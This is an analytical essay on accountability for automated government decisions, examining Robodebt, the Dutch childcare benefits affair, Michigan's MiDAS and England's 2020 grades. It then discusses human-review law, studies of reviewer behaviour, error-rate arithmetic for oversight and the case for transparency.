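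Many lawyers think any assessment of an automated decision should begin with whether the agency had legal authority to make it. If a statute requires an agency to decide on one basis and its software uses another, the decision is not valid. This fault should be easy to find early, because a lawyer can compare the software's method with the statute before the agency sends any letters. Andrews (2022), in *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that government systems should record the legal basis of each decision, so that auditors can trace it to legislation and the person affected can challenge it.

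### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what they earn each fortnight. The youth allowance rule, for example, counts income "in the fortnight in which it is first earned, derived or received", according to the High Court of Australia in *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026).

The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink, had long compared people's declared earnings with tax records. Each year, staff investigated the 20,000 or so mismatches most likely to involve an overpayment by contacting the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Robodebt replaced most of this work with software, and the department planned 866,857 reviews for the scheme's first three financial years. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later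 examined the scheme, and its overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

When tax records showed more income than someone had declared, the department told them to go online and explain the difference. If they did not reply, gave details that did not resolve the mismatch, or agreed that the yearly total was right, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had reported. That period was often the whole financial year, even for someone who had worked for only part of it.

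Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 in earnings evenly over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the real test, that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. The claimant had no income while on benefit, so A$550 was the correct payment. But an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would have reduced it by 0.6 × (1,000 − 100) = A$540. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$7,020. The department could add a 10% penalty, so a person who had declared everything correctly would owe A$7,722.

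Averaging is harmless if someone earns the same amount every fortnight, but hardly any claimants do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed government data for the Royal Commission and described the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, the share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from under 3% for youth payments to between 5% and 10% for parenting payments. For Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, it was about 5%. Most of the others had incomes that varied widely, and more than 80% had periods when their income was more than A$200 a fortnight above or below their average.

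Deanna Amato, whose court case ended the scheme, worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. Carney (2019), a legal academic who had served on the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions, reports that Centrelink wrote to her old address about a debt of A$2,754. Amato learned of the debt when the government took her tax refund of A$1,709.87.

### The shifted burden of proof

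Before Robodebt, officials had to establish that someone owed money, but the new scheme required claimants to show that they did not, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had since closed, and some claimants were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

Officials also made it hard to get help by leaving the compliance team's phone number out of the letters, so that people would have to respond online. In 2015 trials, only about 40% of people had made contact, so averaging would probably decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

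The departments defended averaging as a last resort, based on the best available evidence, for people who had been offered a chance to correct the figures. An agency also has a duty to protect public money, and letting people keep overpayments by ignoring letters would be unfair to those who answered. The Royal Commission accepted that some people owed money.

But a mismatch is only a reason to investigate, and someone's failure to answer a letter is not evidence of how much they earned in a particular fortnight. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could establish a debt only with further evidence that the person's income was steady over exactly the same period, which a statistician would also have wanted.

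### What the government's lawyers told it

Lawyers had been warning the government about averaging since before the scheme began. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received the first four of these pieces of advice or was consulted on them, and the last two arose from court cases:

| Date | Source | Advice on averaging | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
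| Late 2014 | The department's own lawyers | It might not fit the legislation | A minute to ministers in February 2015 said the law would need to change |
| Late 2014 | The department's policy staff | It did not accord with the legislation, and debts might be wrong | The proposal that went to Cabinet left out averaging and said no new law was needed |
| Early 2017 | One of the department's own lawyers | It was open to officials "as a last resort", with no statute or case cited | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system's rules reflected the law |
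| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm | The law did not permit it | The department left the advice in draft and did not act on it |
| March 2019 | The Australian Government Solicitor | It had no basis in statute | Officials sought the Solicitor-General's advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | It could not establish a debt without further evidence | The government conceded Amato's case in November |

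For more than two years, ministers cited the Ombudsman's 2017 report as proof that the scheme was legal. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove that the money was owed, but the department kept using it. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in federal court* reports that, in Amato's case, the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were unlawful.

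The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. Three of the Commission's 57 recommendations would have made the original Cabinet proposal much harder to write. They would require every new budget proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that point, and state whether the Australian Government Solicitor agrees with the advice.

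Unlawful averaging did not depend on full automation. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a separate practice, also unlawful, called income apportionment. The agency spread earnings across two or more benefit fortnights when it was unclear exactly when someone had earned them.

### Compensation and consequences for officials

In 2020, the government promised to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. A court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that this settlement had not taken into account, and in June 2026 a judge approved a second. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the second settlement provides A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of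 A$3,800 each, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The government planned to exempt the payments from tax and from benefit income tests, and to make them by the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

Consequences for individuals were slower and lighter. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as minister and later became Prime Minister. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared Morrison and the other three of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody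 to prosecutors, partly because key admissions made to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

By Bovens's definition, there was accountability in the end. Officials had to explain themselves to a forum that could question them, and the government paid people back. But taxpayers bore nearly all the cost, and the findings about individuals came 11 years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

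### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare benefit. The authority used a discriminatory algorithm, which people often blame, but the algorithm does not explain why the debts were so large.

The algorithm scored benefit applications for risk, and officials manually reviewed those it selected. It influenced who came under suspicion but did not calculate what anyone owed. Some families were suspected without it. In 2014, for example, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud.

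One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, investigated the use of nationality and reported in 2020. It found that using this information was unlawful and discriminatory, and that the model did not need it because less intrusive options were available, according to a government letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's official publications. A later letter published there also examined an indicator based on the age of a person's citizen service number. Immigrants get this number when they register in the country, so a new number can show that an adult arrived recently. Nextens reported that the tax authority was fined €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data.

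The debts were large because, under the repayment rule, the tax authority demanded the whole year's benefit back from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of childcare costs. In an invented example, childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the parents owe €2,000, but they can prove they paid only €1,800. If the benefit covered the same proportion of the €11,800 in proven costs, they would have to return €167. Under the rule, they had to return the full €10,000.

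Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection of families less discriminatory, but a missing receipt could still have ruined anyone selected. A proportionate repayment rule would have protected families regardless of how the authority selected them, though the discrimination would have continued.

This is a difficult case for the lawyers' view. The use of nationality was unlawful, but the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, had repeatedly upheld the repayment rule. It changed its interpretation in October 2019 and held that the authority could reduce repayments in proportion. The rule may have been unlawful all along, but a careful lawyer who checked it against the case law in 2015 would have found judgments in its favour. Checking legal authority in advance would therefore have missed the problem with the repayment rule, which was the most expensive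 part of the affair.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry, but redress is still unfinished. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the redress budget is approaching €12 billion and thousands of objections are waiting. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (October 2026) reported that the government would probably miss its target of completing financial redress by the end of 2027. The group still seeking redress may also grow after a court in The Hague held the state liable in November 2026 for harm to the children of an affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government in parliament about the ruling (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

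### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. It compared what claimants had declared with what employers had reported and treated mismatches as possible fraud. Some mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and MiDAS could spread them evenly across the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned wages while claiming.

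The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. It often went to an online account the person no longer checked. If they did not reply within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without anyone looking at the case. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a US$1,000 discrepancy could become a US$5,000 debt before interest. The state collected the money by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

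Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no evidence of it. A mismatch might be the employer's mistake or the claimant's honest error, and failure to answer a questionnaire does not show that the claimant lied.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were wrong. That rate applies only to automatic findings of fraud, not to all the system's decisions, and some of the people wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. A larger review, which the agency finished in 2017, overturned 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part.

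The automatic findings stopped in August 2015. Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued Michigan, arguing that the state had taken their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a fair chance to respond. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024.

Unlike Australia, Michigan had the legal power to impose the debts, since its law allowed penalties for fraud, but it imposed them without evidence of intent or a fair procedure. The lawyers' view applies here too, because the power to punish fraud does not extend to punishing people for not answering a questionnaire.

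### How much legal authority explains

The view fits Robodebt best, but it is incomplete even there. The Royal Commission pointed out that a law allowing averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively and would certainly have met opposition. Much of the value of requiring legal authority is that it forces ministers to have that argument in public. But if Australia's Parliament had passed such a law, the claimant in the example would still have owed A$7,722 after declaring everything correctly, and the debt would have been lawful but baseless in Creel and Hellman's terms.

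Nobody has established that Ofqual lacked legal authority for England's grades. It was acting under a published ministerial direction and had issued formal rules. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student, threatened a court challenge, arguing that Ofqual's statutory objectives required grades to reliably indicate a student's own knowledge and skills, whereas the model graded schools. This argument put Taylor's objection to the aim in legal terms. It might have succeeded, but the government withdrew the grades before any court considered it.

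### Why the grades fell in days and the debts took years

| | A-level grades | Robodebt | Dutch repayments | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Everyone on one morning | Letters over several years | One family or group at a time, over years | Individual findings over nearly two years |
| Visibility | Students could compare grades with classmates and teachers | Notices did not explain the calculation | Parents often did not know what proof was missing | Many people learned of it when the state took their money |
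| Power of those affected | Backed by parents, schools and MPs | Mostly poor, and under suspicion of cheating | Often poor or from migrant families, and labelled as fraudsters | Unemployed people labelled as fraudsters |
| Time to withdrawal | 4 days | About 3 years from full launch | About 5 years from the 2014 case to the court's change of course | About 22 months |

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI and other algorithmic systems, including the A-level protests. They found that the outcome depended on how clearly people could show harm and who had caused it, how visible and united the challengers were, how they framed the problem, what the institution would lose by changing, and whether anyone could enforce a ruling. Because they chose well-documented cases, their findings suggest which factors to look for but don't measure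 how much each one matters.

Visibility alone cannot explain the difference. Robodebt was a national scandal within four months of its full launch, but ministers responded by attacking the people who complained and insisting that the government was recovering taxpayers' money from the undeserving. That claim was plausible about benefit claimants in a country where politicians of both main parties had long talked about welfare cheats, but it would not have been plausible about 18-year-olds whose exams the government had cancelled.

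Reversal was also much cheaper in England. The CAGs were already on file, so the government could replace every grade at once, and universities bore much of the disruption. Australia's government had counted on Robodebt for most of the A$1.7 billion that a package of measures was meant to save over five years. Ending it meant giving up those savings and admitting that people might be entitled to refunds. The students also had a deadline, because a university place restored in November would have been of little use, while officials could keep arguing about debts indefinitely.

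Finally, the government could deal with debts one at a time because it issued them separately. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, officials recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented both her and Amato (*An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case*, 2020). Few claimants could have fought such a case alone, especially without knowing how the department had calculated the debt. Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026) examined 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, challengers with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those with none won 1 of 11. Stronger cases may be more likely to get access, so these figures do not prove that access helps challengers win.

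Technical quality had little to do with how long these systems lasted. England's grading model had the best technical case of them all but lasted only four days. Robodebt's averaging and MiDAS's automatic fraud findings were never technically defensible, because Robodebt assumed a steady income that hardly any claimants had and MiDAS inferred intent from data that contained no evidence of it. A model for selecting Dutch benefit applications to check could have been defensible without the nationality data, but no model could have justified demanding €10,000 over a missing €200.

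## Does human sign-off catch errors and keep someone responsible?

Michigan's unemployment agency later overturned 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff, about half the rate for those its automated system, MiDAS, made on its own. This gap does not prove that staff caught errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Even with staff involved, the error rate was still very high.

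How well human sign-off works depends largely on what the reviewer can do. Human involvement is meaningful when the reviewer can change the outcome and in practice considers whether to. A reviewer who lacks the time, information, skill or authority to reach a different result gives only nominal sign-off, though the signature on the file looks the same.

### The case for a human in each decision

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, give three reasons for human oversight. The most practical is that people can catch errors, especially when they have information the system lacks. The assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems had met the amputee, and could have corrected the mistake if given the power to depart from the form.

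The second reason for human sign-off is that it keeps someone responsible. Software cannot compensate anyone, and the threat of punishment does not deter it. If a doctor has to confirm an AI system's diagnosis, a patient who receives the wrong treatment can hold someone to account.

The third is empathy. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that the student is looking after younger siblings, and can then offer more time or a different kind of assessment. Respect is also an argument for involving an official, even one who never improves a decision. Someone about to lose their income can reasonably want another person to have thought about their case first. This argument works only if the official does think about the case, because signing an unread file misleads the claimant about how much attention it received.

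A reviewer needs skill and information to catch errors, authority to take responsibility for the decision, and usually some contact with the person affected to empathize with them. An official who approves 200 decisions a day from a screen may have none of these.

### The law in December 2026

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. The last exception matters most for public bodies, because a government can pass a law that permits its own automated decisions.

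According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token approval does not exempt a decision from Article 22. The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A credit agency could say it only supplied a score, while the bank using the score could say its own staff made the decision. The court ruled that the score can be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a risk score that welfare officials almost always follow might count as an automated decision, though the case concerned private lending.

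The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities. Uber has appealed.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the new text would set out when automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. An early draft from the Council, which represents member states, dropped this change, according to the digital rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The wider package was still heading into negotiations in late October, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the old wording still applies.

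Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with what reviewers can do. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies and override their output. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as education and law enforcement, National Law Review reports. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for including too little on how organisations should support their overseers.

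In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Since 5 February 2026, significant automated decisions have been lawful if safeguards are in place, with tighter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data such as health records. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from a general ban with exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Agencies therefore have less reason to add a token human reviewer, though they might still do so to avoid the safeguards.

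The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted tests for this. Under its *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should look at the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result before it affects anyone. This applies to every case, so spot checks are not enough. In the accompanying draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

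### Whether England's grades were automated decisions in law

The ICO said in August 2020 that, according to Ofqual, applying the grading model involved no automated decision-making, because teachers and exam board officers took part in decisions on calculated grades. Ofqual was claiming more human involvement than the teachers' rankings alone, but in larger classes those rankings were the main human contribution to an individual's grade.

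Ofqual's argument would probably fail the ICO's current tests. Under the draft guidance, a decision can still be solely automated if people only supply the data, and designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions. Teachers ranked their students carefully, but they did so before the model ran and could not change its results. The ICO also mentions awarding grades as something that may significantly affect a person. But the draft interprets a law passed five years after the grades were issued, and the government withdrew the grades before any court could rule. The argument was also much stronger for the smallest classes, where the teachers' grades stood.

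### Green's critique

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that better legal definitions will solve the problem. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven called for human involvement to be "meaningful".

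His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Restrictions on solely automated decisions invite rubber-stamping. Officials with real discretion often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges using pretrial risk scores often ignored recommendations to release defendants, and in some places they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

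Green expects little more from "meaningful" oversight. Explanations can make people trust a system more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also sees a contradiction in asking staff to judge when a system's predictions are wrong, since agencies often adopt the system because it predicts better than those staff.

Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems easier to defend. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the reoffending score, when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But courts have no reason to use the score unless it affects some sentences, and in those cases the worries about its accuracy remain. Green concludes that adding a reviewer doesn't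 justify using a system that is too unreliable to use alone, and he would make agencies justify their systems publicly before using them.

That conclusion seems too strong as a general rule. Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions, where the reviewer often has much the same information as the system and uses it less well. Public decisions also go wrong for simpler reasons. An official could see that a file contained no evidence of intent to defraud without being better than MiDAS at prediction. To catch the error and stop the penalty, the official had to open the file, know that fraud requires intent, and have permission to intervene.

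### Experiments with professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Earlier, 528 members of the public had played job or loan applicants. They added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back, so the researchers could measure how each applicant actually performed.

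Each professional then made 12 choices between two applicants and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 people to decide alone, 474 to get recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get them from a "generic" system that used both. They also warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

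Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic system also pushed people towards discriminating against Italians.

Yet the professionals often rejected the system's advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the system, and on average those with AI advice earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals rejected too much of the advice to benefit from its accuracy, but they followed enough of it for its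 bias to affect their decisions.

An important limit of the experiment as a test of human review is that participants saw only the same six facts about each applicant that the generic system used, and could not ask questions or read documents. This removed a good caseworker's main advantage. Some participants raised this themselves in later interviews, saying their value lay in assessing a person's particular situation. They also wanted more guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether they had been right to.

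*Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for automation bias and selective use of advice. In the first, 605 participants received advice that conflicted with other evidence, and they were no more likely to follow it from an algorithm than from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, found the same, but participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether an algorithm or a human expert gave it.

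The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither pattern. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair became a national scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to resist biased recommendations, though nobody knows for how long. The evidence that people use advice selectively therefore comes mainly from members of the public and should not be generalized to officials.

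Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as they get used to a system. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on AI systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A trial in the first month of a new system could therefore overstate how well staff will check it a year later.

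### Override rates in public agencies

Poland's job centres used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the results, but AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2019 that they had questioned fewer than one in 100. Staff were probably rubber-stamping the results, since they were short of time and feared having to justify a change. But the low rate alone isn't proof, because staff would also rarely change the results of a nearly perfect system.

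The best evidence that reviewers can help comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the child-welfare tool show staff some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. Staff could not see which scores were wrong, but they had other information about the family and the allegation.

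*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) covers four years of decisions in the same county. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in how often the county investigated reports, and the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. This runs against what Green found among judges, although a smaller gap does not establish that the decisions were more accurate.

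The Allegheny staff had information that the tool lacked, whereas the Joint Research Centre's participants did not. This probably explains much of the difference in results, though evidence from one county is not much to base a general rule on.

### When a reviewer makes the results worse

A reviewer who catches many errors can still do more harm than good. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong. An official reviews them all and fixes 30% of the wrong ones (150) but overturns 3% of the right ones (285).

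| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors remaining | 500 | 350 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer made wrong | 0 | 285 |
| Total wrong | 500 | 635 |

The official fixes 150 errors and adds 285, because there were 9,500 correct decisions to spoil and only 500 wrong ones to fix. If e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of wrong decisions the reviewer corrects and f the share of right decisions the reviewer spoils, review reduces the number of errors only if:

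c × e > f × (1 − e)

Dividing both sides gives c/f > (1 − e)/e. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. The official in the example is only ten times as likely, and to break even would have to fix 57% of the errors or overturn fewer than 1.6% of the correct decisions.

The same official would be useful with a less accurate system. If 3,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the official would fix 900 and spoil 210, leaving 2,310 wrong. This official reduces the number of errors only when the system gets more than about 9% of decisions wrong, so a more accurate system needs better reviewers.

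The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they are not. Wrongly stopping someone's only income usually does more harm than mistakenly paying them for another month. The official in the example would still be worth having if the errors they fixed were, on average, at least 1.9 times as harmful as the errors they introduced.

An agency can also choose which cases its staff review. Suppose it can identify 1,000 decisions that contain 300 of the 500 errors, perhaps because the records conflict. If the official reviews only those, fixes 90 errors and wrongly changes 21 correct decisions, the total falls from 500 errors to 431, which is better than reviewing everything. The other 9,000 decisions would then count as solely automated under the ICO's draft guidance. That may be a good reason to give the people affected better safeguards, but adding a signature would not improve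 the decisions.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Green's example comes from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief called the investigative work "sloppy" and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

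The officers were partly to blame, since the match was clearly wrong and they could have investigated further. But they had not chosen to use a system with that error rate in a mostly Black city. Disciplining them dealt with one bad investigation without examining the decision to use the system.

A signature identifies what Bovens calls an actor, but that person may be unable to explain the output or fix its cause. It would be fairer to hold reviewers responsible only for what they could realistically have noticed and changed, and to hold the people who chose the system, set the workload and wrote the instructions responsible for the rest.

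Removing the named official altogether creates another problem, as Robodebt's claimants found when their letters left out the compliance team's phone number. A named official who can reopen the file helps the person affected, even if that official should not be blamed for the system.

### How an auditor could tell meaningful review from nominal review

The ICO's tests are a good start, but an agency could satisfy several of them with paperwork alone, so an auditor would need to see how reviewers behave.

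| What the reviewer needs | Warning sign | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Overrides need special permission or count against staff targets | Trace what happened to past overrides and to the staff who made them |
| Time | Staff approve cases faster than anyone could read them | Compare time logs with how long a careful reading takes |
| Information | Staff see the score but not the evidence | Check whether staff open the documents and can contact the person |
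| Skill | Staff cannot say when the system tends to fail | Plant cases with known errors |
| Independent judgement | Staff change their minds to match the system | Give similar staff the same cases with and without the output |

The last test also suggests having reviewers record their own preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice. Green points to experiments in which people who had to do this made better use of the algorithm. It takes longer, so it would reduce the savings from automation.

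Override rates are easier to collect but can mislead. The official in the invented example changes 435 of the 10,000 decisions, and about two-thirds of those changes are mistakes. An auditor who saw only the 4.35% override rate might take it as a sign of healthy independence. Requiring more overrides could lead to more mistakes, because staff can meet a quota by changing correct decisions.

An auditor can plant both wrong and correct decisions in reviewers' workload to measure how often they fix errors and how often they overturn correct decisions. Suppose the auditor plants 200 wrong decisions and 1,000 correct ones, using invented files so that nobody's benefits are at risk. If staff fix 60 of the wrong ones and overturn 30 of the correct ones, the true rates probably lie between 24% and 36% for fixing errors and between 2% and 4% for overturning correct decisions. Even the most favourable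 figures, 36% and 2%, mean that reviewers fix errors at only 18 times the rate at which they overturn correct decisions. If the system were wrong 5% of the time, they would need a ratio of 19 just to fix as many decisions as they spoil. The auditor would have good reason to tell the agency to change how it reviews cases. Repeating the test after a year would show whether staff had become less watchful.

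This works best when a decision has a clear right answer, such as whether someone's wages were above a limit. With risk scores, nobody can know for certain whether a particular child would have come to harm, so an auditor may have to plant errors in the records, such as another family's history.

Planted errors also cannot test whether the rule that reviewers apply is sound. A Dutch official who carefully checked a family's file against the repayment rule would have found the missing €200, confirmed the €10,000 demand, and passed the test.

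## Does transparency let people hold a public body to account?

A reviewer inside an agency applies its rules, including a rule that turns a missing €200 into a €10,000 debt. People outside can object to the rule itself, but only if they can find out what it is.

### Lazar's argument for explanation

Lazar argues that power must be used in the right way and by people with the right to use it, and that neither is possible in secret. By power he means one-way control over other people's prospects, options or beliefs. He thinks this control threatens people's freedom from interference, their standing as equals and their collective control over how they live, even when officials mean well. Citizens reduce the threat by setting rules for officials and by being able to withdraw their authority. But citizens can't enforce the rules without knowing whether officials follow them, or sensibly renew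 officials' authority without knowing how they use it. Lazar concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether officials are using power properly and have the right to it, which he calls the publicity requirement.

In his example, a town uses a secret computer process to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The computer may have chosen the stranger, but you cannot check, so it is doubtful that the order gives you any reason to obey.

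Lazar argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. If the state reaches the right result by an unauthorised method, that person may have no complaint, but other citizens do, because they decide who may exercise power and how. Citizens need to know which rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse the result, and who made the important choices. They don't need to understand how a neural network works internally.

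One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would prefer a drug that works to one whose workings doctors understand. Lazar replies that trials can test a drug, and that doctors usually want what their patients want. Government predictions often can't be tested in this way, and the government often has aims other than the interests of the people affected. Nobody could check the 2020 grades against exams that never took place, for instance, and Ofqual had to protect national standards as well as each student's interests.

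His argument supports the conclusion that a government lacks legitimacy if nobody can check what it does, but it does not show that a government open to checking will correct its mistakes.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A public body can disclose that a system exists, how it works, how well it performs or why it reached a particular decision, and each kind of disclosure is useful for different things.

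| Disclosure | What people can do with it | England's grades in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Ask questions and object before it starts | Public from the spring |
| How it works | Compare the rule with the law, or argue that it is unfair | Principles in April, full method on results day |
| How well it performs | Judge whether the error rate is tolerable | Results day |
| Why it decided one case | Look for a mistake and decide whether to appeal | No individual explanation |

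Ofqual's technical report ran to more than 300 pages, and few public bodies publish that much about a statistical model. But it came out on results day, too late for critics to change the design, though they could use it to attack the decision. The report may not have mattered much to the reversal, since Taylor's account of that weekend is mostly about how the plan for appeals based on mock exam results collapsed, not about anything readers found in the report.

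Robodebt shows that people may know a system exists and still be unable to challenge its decisions. The scheme was widely known across the country within months, but its letters didn't explain how the debts were calculated, so a claimant could be sure that a debt was wrong without being able to say why.

### Arkansas, Houston and SyRI

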